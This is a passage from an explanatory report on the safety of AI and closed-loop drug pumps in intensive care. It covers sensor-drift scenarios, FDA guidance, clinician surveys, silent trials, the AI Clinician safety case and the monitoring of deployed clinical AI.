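| 20 | 65 | 75 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 65 | 85 | 0.25 (limit) |
| 50 | 60 | 85 | 0.25 |

For the first 40 minutes the nurse sees a steady pressure reading of 65 and hears no alarm. Researchers using the same sensor would record that the device was on target 100% of the time. The only sign of trouble is the dose, which has risen by two thirds. But patients with septic shock often need more noradrenaline because they are getting sicker, so she may well conclude that this patient is too, and call a doctor to treat a decline that isn't happening. The researchers asked the doctors in the simulation suite to judge each dose, but nobody asks the nurse to do this.

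An arm cuff would expose the fault. After 20 minutes, it would show about 75 while the screen showed 65. The two methods can ordinarily differ by 10, so she would then open the arterial sensor to the air, where it should read zero but would read about −10.

To keep the patient's real pressure below 85 mmHg, the nurse has 40 minutes from the start of the drift to find the fault and lower the dose. If she takes a cuff reading at minute 20, she has 20 minutes left. A routine hourly reading could come too late. A slower drift would give her more time, but the dose would rise over several hours, making the change harder to notice. If someone lowers the bed instead, the full 15 mmHg error appears at once and the pump may correct for it within minutes. Once the nurse finds the fault, she can lower the dose, and the excess wears off quickly.

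A drift in the other direction is more dangerous. If the sensor reads too high, the pump lowers the dose, and after 20 minutes the patient's real pressure is 55 while the screen still shows 65. A falling dose normally means a patient is recovering, so the nurse has even less reason to check with the cuff.

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, recommend analysing errors in the machine's model of the world separately from decisions that would be bad even if that model were perfect. The drifting sensor causes an error of the first kind. Raising the dose is correct when the pressure really is below 65, so a hospital that tested only the control rule would find nothing wrong with it.

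### Why limits and a second sensor help

The dose limit protects the woman even if nobody is watching. Her real pressure stops at 85 instead of reaching 95 after an hour and continuing to rise. The fault also becomes visible, because the pump can no longer compensate and the reading on the screen begins to fall. At 60, the reading might set off a low-pressure alarm.

That alarm could still mislead the nurse. She would see a pressure of 60 and a pump at its maximum dose, and the obvious response, raising the limit, would make things worse. A better message would prompt her to check the pressure with a cuff before changing the limit. A patient who really is deteriorating may also need more than the limit of 0.25. An upper limit doesn't help when the sensor reads too high, so the device also needs a limit on how far it can lower the dose without someone's approval.

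A second sensor can reveal the fault earlier. Suppose that the device takes a cuff reading every 15 minutes and stops adjusting the dose when the two sensors' readings differ by more than 10. The difference is 7.5 at minute 15 and 15 at minute 30, so at minute 30 the device holds the dose at about 0.23 and alerts the nurse. It can't identify the faulty sensor, but the constant dose keeps her real pressure at about 80 while the nurse finds out which one is wrong.

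The second sensor must be able to fail independently of the first. If two arterial sensors were on the same stand and someone lowered the bed, both would read too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Safety engineers look for such single points of failure, parts whose failure alone can cause harm, and McDermid and colleagues think this established practice still applies to autonomous systems. They also want designers to plan for situations where handing control back to a human is impracticable. When the nurse is busy with another patient, for example, the device can hold the dose constant for a few minutes.

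Suppose a nurse notices 60% of sensor faults in time, leaving 40% uncorrected. If she becomes less watchful and notices only 20%, the uncorrected share doubles to 80%. Now suppose a cuff comparison also catches 90% of faults, regardless of what the nurse notices, and someone always answers its alarm. The uncorrected share is then 4% when she is watchful and 8% when she is less so. Her lapse still doubles the share, but only 4 more faults in 100 reach the patient, compared with 40 more without the cuff comparison.

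Software can also tolerate some kinds of bad data without a second sensor. *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* describes a computer simulation in which a controller that gives fluid kept working even when a measurement it relied on varied widely from the true value. Errors that scatter in both directions partly cancel out over many readings, but a drift is harder to tolerate because it pushes every dose the same way.

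### What the FDA asks manufacturers to consider

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is legally non-binding guidance for manufacturers. It points out that a clinician's role can change from active to passive, and names four problems that may follow: complacency (monitoring the device less often or less carefully because one doesn't expect errors), automation bias, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill.

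Like Bainbridge, the FDA warns that automatic control can hide a decline by compensating for it. It therefore recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and warning the user when the device is close to its safe limits, for instance when a pump has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

The FDA suggests that some devices may need to detect sensor drift and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. It adds that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough to control a treatment. This makes sense because a doctor who sees an odd reading can pause to consider it, while a controller responds straight away.

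When a device switches to a fallback mode, the clinician who takes over needs to know what the device has been doing. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the pump could continue at a set dose and show why it switched, how much drug it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. The FDA tells manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time and to verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback requires. If the clinician later restarts the automatic mode, the device should prompt her to enter any treatment she gave in the meantime, so that it doesn't exceed a safe total.

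The agency recognises that mistakes in using automation are hard to predict. It recommends that manufacturers who run clinical studies collect data on how users respond to faults and fallback modes. Those data could provide the measurement missing from the published trials if manufacturers made them public. For controllers built with machine learning, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data. Its guidance contains no specific design recommendations for these controllers, and it advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency.

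In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, diabetes clinicians in England also worried about lost skills. They expected that patients using insulin pumps that respond to a glucose sensor would become less familiar with the skills for daily injections, which they would need when the system failed. The study did not measure whether this happened, and it concerned patients at home rather than in intensive care. But these patients still had to count the carbohydrates in their meals and enter them, so they kept practising part of the task, unlike a nurse using a fully automated pump.

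### The York project on automated infusions

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that studied infusions in intensive care before autonomous pumps were in routine use. The team defined four scenarios with different levels of automation and used three methods to look for hazards.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method models work as a network of connected activities to examine how ordinary variation in one affects the others. Project members used it to study why staff give infusions differently. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, analysts divide a task into steps and identify the mistakes a person could make at each. The third method was the SMART approach of NHS Digital, the body then responsible for health service technology in England.

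A step-by-step analysis might show that a nurse could forget to set the sensor to zero, while the network method is better suited to faults such as the lowered bed, where nobody makes an obvious mistake in handling the pump.

The project combined its results into six recommendations. One, which addresses this kind of case, is to analyse hazards across the whole clinical pathway or system, since an analysis of the pump alone could easily leave out the bed. Another is for developers to design for staff's awareness of the situation, for handover between clinicians and the machine, and for variation in how people perform. A third is to provide training that maintains core clinical skills and teaches the limits of AI. The other three concern patients' experience, new specialist roles for AI in hospitals, and regulation.

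Hazard analysis can identify where a check might fail, but not how often nurses would catch the fault. A hospital could use the York scenarios to choose which faults to plant in a simulator, then measure how many minutes pass before someone uses the cuff.

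## Interviews and surveys: which intensive care tasks staff would automate

In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) divided intensive care work into tasks and asked how much of each an AI should do. They asked both data scientists who develop such systems and clinicians who would have to work with them.

### Six tasks, two groups

Bienefeld watched intensive care staff during 30 morning shifts, and the team sorted the staff's work into six core tasks. Nineteen data scientists from universities and health technology companies then took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts vote anonymously, see the group's votes and reasons, and vote again. The team counted agreement above 70% as consensus, and the experts reached it for every task by the third round. The team also interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses.

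The data scientists chose among four levels, which are not those of the Festor scale:

- Level 1: AI can't significantly improve on human performance.
- Level 2: AI helps, but a human is always needed.
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
- Level 4: AI does the task without human input, and humans act as troubleshooters.

Because level 4 keeps humans as troubleshooters, it is closer to Festor's level 3 than to his level 4.

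| Task | Data scientists' level (final agreement) | Data scientists in favour of using AI | What clinicians wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring patient data | 4 (73%) | 92% | Full automation, if they no longer have to supervise it |
| Documenting | 3 (90%) | 100% | High automation, with staff looking for errors |
| Analysing medical data | 3 (100%) | 92% | Advice they can follow or not |
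| Prescribing | 2 (90%) | 92% | Advice only |
| Diagnosing | 2 (90%) | 53% | Advice, with the final decision theirs |
| Interacting with patients | 1 (90%) | 0% | No AI |

The clinicians didn't vote on levels, so the last column summarises what they said in interviews.

One data scientist compared monitoring to weather forecasting, where there are too many data points for a person to interpret. Clinicians liked the idea of automating it, provided it reduced their work. A nurse said that with existing systems staff still have to watch the patient themselves, which is "double effort" and leaves less time for care. Clinicians most wanted to be rid of documentation, and a senior doctor described residents staying for hours after their shifts to finish it. Clinicians interviewed for *Humanizing care in the ICU* also wanted AI to help with documentation and with sorting through charts. They would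 then have to review AI drafts, in which omissions are hard to see.

One nurse hoped that AI analysis could predict delirium early enough for staff to prevent it. Data scientists and clinicians both wanted a human in charge of prescribing, the data scientists because of costly mistakes and legal liability, and the clinicians because of patient safety. A resident welcomed warnings about drug interactions but thought it "too dangerous" for a system to start a treatment itself.

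Data scientists and clinicians disagreed most about diagnosis. Nearly half of the data scientists opposed using AI for it even if it were technically feasible, because of bias and poor transparency, and some feared it would take away an essential part of being a doctor. All of the clinicians favoured AI help if they kept the final decision. None worried about their own status, but they did worry that AI would treat every patient alike. One nurse observed that some patients feel fine with a blood pressure of 60 while others collapse. This variation is also a reason not to let a pump hold every patient's blood pressure at 65.

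Neither group wanted AI to interact with patients, because both thought that this requires human empathy.

### How much weight the votes can bear

The agreement figures are less precise than they look. Bienefeld and colleagues report 19 data scientists, but their percentages for the automation levels fit a group of 11, and they count one expert as 9.1%. If 11 people voted, support for fully automated monitoring rose from 7 votes to 8 in the last round, which was enough to pass the 70% threshold. The researchers acknowledge that showing experts the group's votes can lead them to conform as well as to really change their minds.

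They also propose a rule for choosing a level. They advise level 4 for an AI that is nearly perfectly reliable and raises no ethical concerns, on the grounds that people can't watch an automated system continuously. They advise level 2 or 3 for a less reliable AI whose results clinicians can interpret, and level 1 or no AI if it is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians remain accountable.

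The argument about watching agrees with the vigilance research Bainbridge cited, and it counts against a pump that changes doses under a nurse's constant supervision. But the rule depends on the hospital knowing that the AI is nearly perfect. One data scientist thought that patients wouldn't die if automated monitoring sometimes failed, but that is true only if somebody else notices the problem, and staff who have stopped watching may miss it.

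### Adjusting a treatment and choosing one

Most respondents to a larger survey seem to disagree with the resident who called automatic treatment too dangerous. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 510 people, mostly in Europe. Of these, 79% would accept a system that adjusts ventilator settings automatically.

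Familiarity may explain much of this. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had encountered closed-loop ventilation at least once, but only 13% had encountered decision support systems. In the same survey, 68% would refuse a decision support tool if they couldn't reproduce its rule. At least 48% must be willing to let a machine act but not to let it decide by a rule they can't reproduce. They would find a pump with a written control rule and a target set by a doctor more acceptable than a learned model that only recommends doses, even though the pump is more automated.

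Respondents who had already used AI were less likely to refuse tools with opaque rules and worried less that inaccurate results would mislead them. They may have learned that their tools were reliable or become complacent, and a survey of attitudes can't distinguish between these explanations.

Staff also trust AI less when patients are sicker. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Three quarters would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 47% for one who was deteriorating and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

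Five of the interviewed prescribers also worked through a case of septic shock. Like the doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, they saw little need for AI in routine steps such as giving the first fluids. They were more open to using it to choose a blood pressure drug or manage fluids later on. This preference makes checking harder, because clinicians would easily recognise a bad answer to a routine question but want help with questions that have no agreed answer, where a wrong recommendation is hardest to identify.

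### What staff say they need in order to check

For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three resident doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. One doctor was uncomfortable with being told what to do and wanted to see the data first. The group thought staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". But the same doctor worried that a list of three options would stop people thinking of a fourth. The ranked list in Spitzer and colleagues' radiology trial may have had that effect.

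In larger surveys, most doctors also wanted to see what lies behind an output. *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Van der Meijden, de Hond and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 Dutch doctors about software that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. Of these doctors, 89% considered it important to know which factors had contributed to the prediction. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 445 doctors with intensive care experience, and 87% said that the treating doctor must always be able to understand an AI's results.

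An equal share of the German doctors said that objective values alone are not always enough for a medical decision. The Bristol staff made the same point when they described standing at the end of the bed and looking at the patient. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul, who discussed five scenarios, including one with persuasive but misleading AI advice. One nurse said that the monitor readings an AI relies on may be wrong, so she would check them first and then reassess the patient. Her check would find the error in the case of the woman with septic shock if it included the height of the sensor.

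The doctors in Bristol wanted reasons grouped by organ system, because they already review charts that way. One suggested a flag to show staff that "brain and cardiovascular" problems were delaying a patient's discharge. A cardiovascular summary that put pressure next to heart rate might also help staff notice the misplaced sensor.

These reasons differ from the explanations that developers tend to give. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed the design of a tool in a Zurich neurological intensive care unit. The tool predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that can follow a bleed around it. The developers displayed Shapley values, which show how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. A senior doctor had no use for the values that changed over time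 and said, "I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know what the team had done on the day the risk was high, and whether the patient later developed the condition.

The Zurich clinicians judged a score by whether it made clinical sense. This works well for catching absurd outputs but poorly for catching believable errors, such as a higher dose for a patient whose monitor shows 55. It can also lead doctors to reject a correct output. One resident doubted a high score because it depended partly on white blood cells, which the resident didn't know were linked to the condition. The researchers warn of confirmation bias here. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of hospital clinicians, a senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink, which helps only when the AI is right.

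Finally, staff want to be free to decline an AI's suggestions. A Bristol doctor would "respectfully ignore" a suggestion that didn't fit the patient and said the team does this all the time. The Istanbul nurses wanted to be able to question, delay or override a recommendation, partly because they expected to be blamed for following a bad one. At Emory, 10 of 11 interviewees preferred an opt-in alert to an opt-out one, although the two versions also differed in wording. All of this assumes that the AI waits for a response before acting, which a level 2 pump does not do.

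The Dutch survey suggests that clinicians may need to know the average risk to interpret a prediction, but may not know to ask for it. Doctors in Leiden would postpone a discharge at a median predicted risk of 40%, and those in Amsterdam at 20%. The researchers had not told them that only about 5% of patients die or return within the week, so most predictions lie near 5%. A Leiden doctor waiting for 40% might almost never see a score that high, and would dismiss a score of 20% even though it was nearly four times the average.

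### What time allows

Most of these checks take time. A senior doctor in Zurich said that staff must be able to see "within minutes" whether a high score makes sense, because patients with this kind of bleed can get worse very quickly. In the Dutch survey, 69% said their workload left time to consider the discharge score. Doctors usually consider discharge at a handover or on a ward round.

Suppose that checking an AI output against the patient and the raw data takes two minutes. In a unit with 12 patients, checking one discharge score per patient per day would take 24 minutes a day. If an AI updated each patient's noradrenaline dose every 15 minutes, checking every update would take 96 minutes per hour. The unit would have time for the check its staff describe on the discharge scores but not on the doses, unless the software flagged only substantial dose changes for review.

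So staff also ask for brevity. The Bristol group wanted a short summary inside the software they already use, with details available on request, and an Emory nurse predicted that people would avoid a tool that made them click more. Showing details only on request is a reasonable compromise, but a busy doctor may never open them, and would then see only what the software had selected.

### Preferences are not detection rates

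Interviews are a good way to find where a check is likely to fail. They revealed the double monitoring, the unreliable vital signs and the dislike of extra clicks, none of which appears in a log of accepted recommendations. They also revealed workarounds, as in Zurich, where clinicians had to open the patient's record in a separate system to judge whether a score was plausible.

But most participants were describing how they would behave with tools they hardly knew. Among the Istanbul nurses, 92% had never or rarely used AI for clinical problems, and 73% of the German doctors had not knowingly used it at work. In *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, a survey about weaning patients from continuous kidney support, 120 of 171 French doctors favoured bringing AI tools into practice despite limited experience with them. Opinions can change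 once clinicians try a tool. The Zurich clinicians first agreed that explanations were important, but found the standard ones in the prototype unhelpful.

The samples are also selective. Only 8% of the doctors Giebel and colleagues contacted replied, and 92% of those included held senior positions, so the survey provides little information about the residents who would handle most recommendations at night.

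None of these studies counted how many errors staff caught. One Istanbul nurse said "I must check everything", but in a simulation by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors looked at the monitor and chart no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Of the staff surveyed by Theilen and colleagues, 81% feared that clinicians would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection.

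## Reliability evidence and monitoring that a hospital can gather

Clinicians can't detect some AI failures at the bedside, however carefully they check. The University Hospital of Bern found one in its intensive care unit while piloting MedLog, a logging system described in *A global log for medical AI* (2025). For three months, MedLog recorded the output of BEACON, an AI that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff had reported frequent alarms just after admission, but the log also revealed that BEACON had failed to sound alarms at other times, which staff couldn't have noticed.

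### Failures that appear only across many patients

Poor calibration is one such failure. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of getting worse, and 40 of them get worse. A doctor who has seen ten of these patients would expect two to get worse if the AI were right. With a true risk of 40%, there is still about a one in six chance that two or fewer of the ten get worse, so she could easily notice nothing wrong. Among all 100 patients, the gap between 20 and 40 is far too large to be chance.

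Averages can hide errors in a subgroup. Suppose a dosing AI is wrong for 25% of patients with long-standing high blood pressure, who make up a tenth of the total, and for 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 7%, only slightly worse than the 5% for most patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, with one generation of equipment or for one group of patients.

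Drift is a change in performance over time as patients, practice or data change. It can begin before a hospital starts using the system. The AI Clinician, which recommends doses for treating sepsis, was trained on 17,083 patients in a Boston database covering 2001 to 2012, as Nagendran and colleagues describe. Treatment habits and laboratory methods have changed since then. A doctor who joined the unit last year needs a log to compare the AI's current advice with the advice it gave five years ago.

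### Local validation and silent trials

A hospital can start with local validation, which means running the AI on the hospital's own past records and comparing its outputs with what happened. This is worth doing even for a widely used product, since the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied greatly between hospitals. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing AI before deployment, adds checks for problems that an overall accuracy figure doesn't show: subgroups with worse results, outputs that change when the same information is encoded differently, and alert thresholds where a small adjustment has a large effect.

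Hospitals should also check what data the AI had when it made each prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models that used only administrative data and records of the care team's activity from about 42.9 million hospital stays. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, they came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record. A doctor who orders blood cultures, for example, already suspects an infection. An AI that relies on such orders may predict sepsis well but mostly reflect the doctor's own suspicion, so its agreement with her is a weak check. The hospital has to test the AI on data from before she recognised the problem to find out whether it can warn her of something she has missed.

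The next step is a silent trial, in which a fixed version of the AI runs on live data with its output hidden from staff. Testing on past records can't fully show whether the whole system will work on live data, because some results may arrive too late or not at all. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, cites a scoping review that found 75 of them in 16 countries.

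Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, tested an AI's predictions of length of stay on 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services over six months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that they stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and calculated accuracy each month. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* describes a similar test, which it calls shadow mode, in an NHS chest X-ray project. The project team used the results to help prepare its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

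For a drug-selection AI in cardiology, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase to measure calibration, subgroup results, delays, missing data and how often patients fall outside the group the AI was built for. The consensus paper *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* suggests that shorter silent trials can be enough for lower-risk tools. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project writing guidance on silent trials, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

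A trial has to be fairly long to rule out rare errors. If reviewers find no dangerous output among n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval). With no dangerous outputs in 300 cases, the rate could therefore be as high as 1%, or nearly three dangerous doses a day in a unit that sets 288 doses daily.

Silent trials can't show how clinicians will respond to the AI's output, because they don't see it. If the AI recommends doses, a silent trial also can't show whether its dose would have been better, because every patient received the dose the doctor chose. It can show how often the AI would have recommended something that specialists agree is dangerous, if the hospital has written down what counts as dangerous.

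### The safety case for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a safety engineering method called AMLAS to the AI Clinician. In AMLAS, developers start from the harm a system could cause, turn each hazard into a requirement for the model, test the model against it, and then change the model and test again. Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so they defined four decisions that would be wrong under almost any view: giving too little or too much fluid, and giving too little or too much of the vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure).

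The team then searched 984,269 decision points in the Boston records for patients at risk of each hazard. In the table, pressures are in mmHg and vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rather poor guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

| Unsafe decision | Decision points with a patient at risk | How often doctors had made it |
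| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pressure below 55: no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean pressure above 95: the highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65) | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Mean pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated and central venous pressure of 15 or more: the highest fluid rate (over 240 ml per hour) | 9,409 | 37.4% |

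For each hazard, the researchers compared how often doctors had made the unsafe decision with how often the AI would have recommended it for the same patients. They repeated the comparison with several blood pressure cutoffs because doctors disagree on where low or high pressure begins. The AI recommended the unsafe decision significantly less often than doctors made it for three of the four hazards. The difference was not significant for the third hazard, which had the fewest patients. The statistical test treats every decision as independent, although many decisions concern the same patient, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

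Many of the decisions behind the 53.7% figure may have been reasonable. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the four scenarios to identify which patients received "unsafe" care, and found that doctors more often left low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well. The team had tried to exclude patients near the end of life whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but some probably remained. Other patients needed unusually high pressure because of a brain haemorrhage. A doctor who realised that a sensor was reading too low would also appear in these records to have ignored a pressure of 54. The comparison therefore probably makes the AI look better than it is, because treating patients whom doctors had good reason to leave alone counts in its favour.

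The team then retrained the model with a new reward. The original reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care. The new one also subtracted 30 points for each unsafe decision in the training records, an amount the researchers found by trial and error.

| Who decided | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
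| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues describe this as a 12% reduction compared with doctors. Retraining itself removed only 1,150 unsafe recommendations, or about 6% of the original model's total. The retrained AI still made almost 19,000 recommendations that its designers had defined as dangerous. They counted these on its training data, so the rate could be different for new patients. One possible reason the penalty did so little is that the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and gives everyone in a group the same advice. If a group includes patients with pressures of 54 and 64, the AI can't treat them differently.

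The researchers conclude that the added safety didn't noticeably harm performance. They base this on the estimated average reward each strategy would have earned, which was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for doctors. They say a drop was expected because the new reward subtracts points for unsafe decisions. But that change puts the two AI figures on different scales, so they can't show that retraining left performance unharmed. Both figures are also estimates of what would have happened under different doses, based on records of patients treated by doctors.

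As a simpler safeguard alongside the four rules, a hospital could add software outside the model that blocks any recommendation that breaks a rule and calls a doctor. This would stop all of the unsafe recommendations the rules describe, instead of 6% of them. Neither the rules nor the software would help the woman with the misplaced sensor, because raising her noradrenaline to 0.20 at a displayed pressure of 55 breaks none of the rules, and any rule based on the same sensor would use the false value. Festor and colleagues list further hazards for a complete system, such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure, and call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

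### Monitoring an AI in use

Published accounts of AI in hospitals seldom describe what happens after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 deployment studies, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. A hospital can monitor its AI without describing this in a paper, so the finding doesn't quite establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. It does leave other hospitals with few examples to copy.

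One exception is *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which describes an AI agent built into a hospital's record system. The agent's developers combined experiments, clinicians' live feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking in one continuous process.

Guidance on what to measure is also thin. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources, only one of which was a guideline. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The AUC was among the most common measures, usually with little justification for choosing it. It depends only on how the AI ranks patients, so it would not change if every predicted risk fell to half its correct value. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would miss this, and a unit that reviews patients with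 a predicted risk above 80% would no longer review anyone, since a halved risk can't exceed 50%.

Calibration would reveal the problem, but it becomes harder to interpret once staff can see the predictions. Suppose the AI gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, staff respond well and only 25 deteriorate. The AI now looks too pessimistic, although its warnings may have prevented 15 cases. If engineers lowered the prediction to 25%, staff might respond less and more patients would deteriorate. Staff don't see the predictions in the silent trial, so its calibration results avoid this effect and are worth keeping for comparison. For a dosing AI that predicts blood pressure after each change, the hospital can compare the prediction with the measured pressure.

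Estimating an AI's error rate precisely in a subgroup requires more patients than many units have. If an AI was wrong for 5 of 20 patients in a subgroup, its true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Hospitals that use the same version of the AI could pool their results, but this would hide a fault that affects only one of them.

A hospital can log how often each input is missing or out of date. This can be an early sign of trouble because the hospital doesn't have to wait for patient outcomes to see it. If the laboratory feed fails and the software fills the gap with a normal lactate value, a very sick patient will look healthier than she is, and the AI's recommendation may look ordinary.

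Outcomes such as deaths and days on a ventilator matter most, but many things besides the AI affect them. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* recommends also tracking unintended consequences, changes in inputs, alert frequency and overrides. It recommends evaluating the system again whenever someone changes the model, the threshold or the inputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, on joint replacement, recommends deciding in advance which results will lead the hospital to retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool. These recommendations seem sensible, but neither review shows that hospitals following them catch more failures.

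### What a falling override rate means

Overrides are easy to count because the software already records them, and they are a useful source of cases to investigate. A former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia told Pulse+IT, a trade publication, that feedback from clinicians' overrides was one of the most valuable ways of overseeing its AI triage service. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one NHS organisation studied disagreements between clinicians and an AI that looks for fractures, then used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects.

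The override rate is ambiguous. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations in its first month and 1,000 in the same month a year later, and the override rate falls from 16% to 11.2%. Two very different changes could explain the fall.

| | First month | A year later, if the AI has improved | A year later, if checking has weakened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
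| Wrong recommendations rejected | 70 | 14 | 40 |
| Acceptable recommendations rejected | 90 | 98 | 72 |
| Override rate | 16% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 30 | 6 | 60 |

The number of errors that get past the doctors falls by four fifths in one case and doubles in the other, but a manager can't tell from the override rate which has happened.

A hospital can tell whether the AI has improved or checking has weakened by recording doctors' judgments before they see the AI's answer. Suppose that in a sample of cases from the first month, doctors' own doses differed from the AI's 24% of the time, and doctors kept their own dose in two thirds of these cases, or 16% of the sample. If the AI has since improved, doctors' first choices should differ from its advice less often, perhaps 17% of the time, and doctors should still keep their own dose in two thirds of those cases.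 If checking has weakened, their first choices should still differ 24% of the time, but they should keep their own dose in fewer than half of those cases.

Doctors' first choices can also move closer to the AI's because doctors have picked up its habits, including its bad ones. Independent reviewers therefore still need to establish what the right choice was in some cases, including some where the doctor and the AI agreed. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and repeating the unaided measurement over time to catch fading skill. Recording a dose first also takes time, so a unit that gets 48 recommendations an hour might do it for only one of them.

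### Errors that clinicians and AI share

The same recorded judgments can show whether the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a second opinion improves safety only if it fails on different cases from the first. They propose an audit for hospitals that plan to use a language model. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan unaided, a fixed version of the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. They illustrate the audit with an invented example of 1,000 cases.

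| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of the 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%), but both are wrong in 15. In the model's other 60 errors, the clinician already had the right answer, so the disagreement could alert her. A clinician who relied only on her own first judgment would therefore miss a fifth of the model's errors, even if she never deferred to it. If the errors were independent, she would miss about a tenth.

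Some overlap is likely because certain cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment with 27 independently written versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, in mammography, tumours that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. The misplaced sensor would cause a different kind of shared error, because the doctor and the AI would both reason correctly from the same false reading.

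The overlap between the model's errors and clinicians' errors can also grow after launch, a change that has been called complementarity drift. An update might make the model better at easy cases and worse at those where clinicians struggle, so that its average accuracy rises while it catches fewer of their mistakes. Clinicians may also learn to defer to the model, so the audit has to be repeated with clinicians who are using it.

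The audit needs a large number of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that threshold. They calculate that a model whose errors were independent of the doctor's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few intensive care units could have 20,000 cases reviewed. A smaller audit is still useful for finding out which kinds of case both the doctor and the model get wrong. The framework is conceptual, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published this four-way breakdown for its own cases.

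### When the AI should call a human

Before an AI can abstain and call a human, someone has to decide how uncertain it must be to do so, and a silent trial can supply the data. For example, the hospital could sort 1,000 outputs from the trial by the AI's stated confidence and have specialists judge which were wrong.

| Confidence | Outputs | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | 600 | 6 |
| 85% to 95% | 250 | 15 |
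| 70% to 85% | 100 | 19 |
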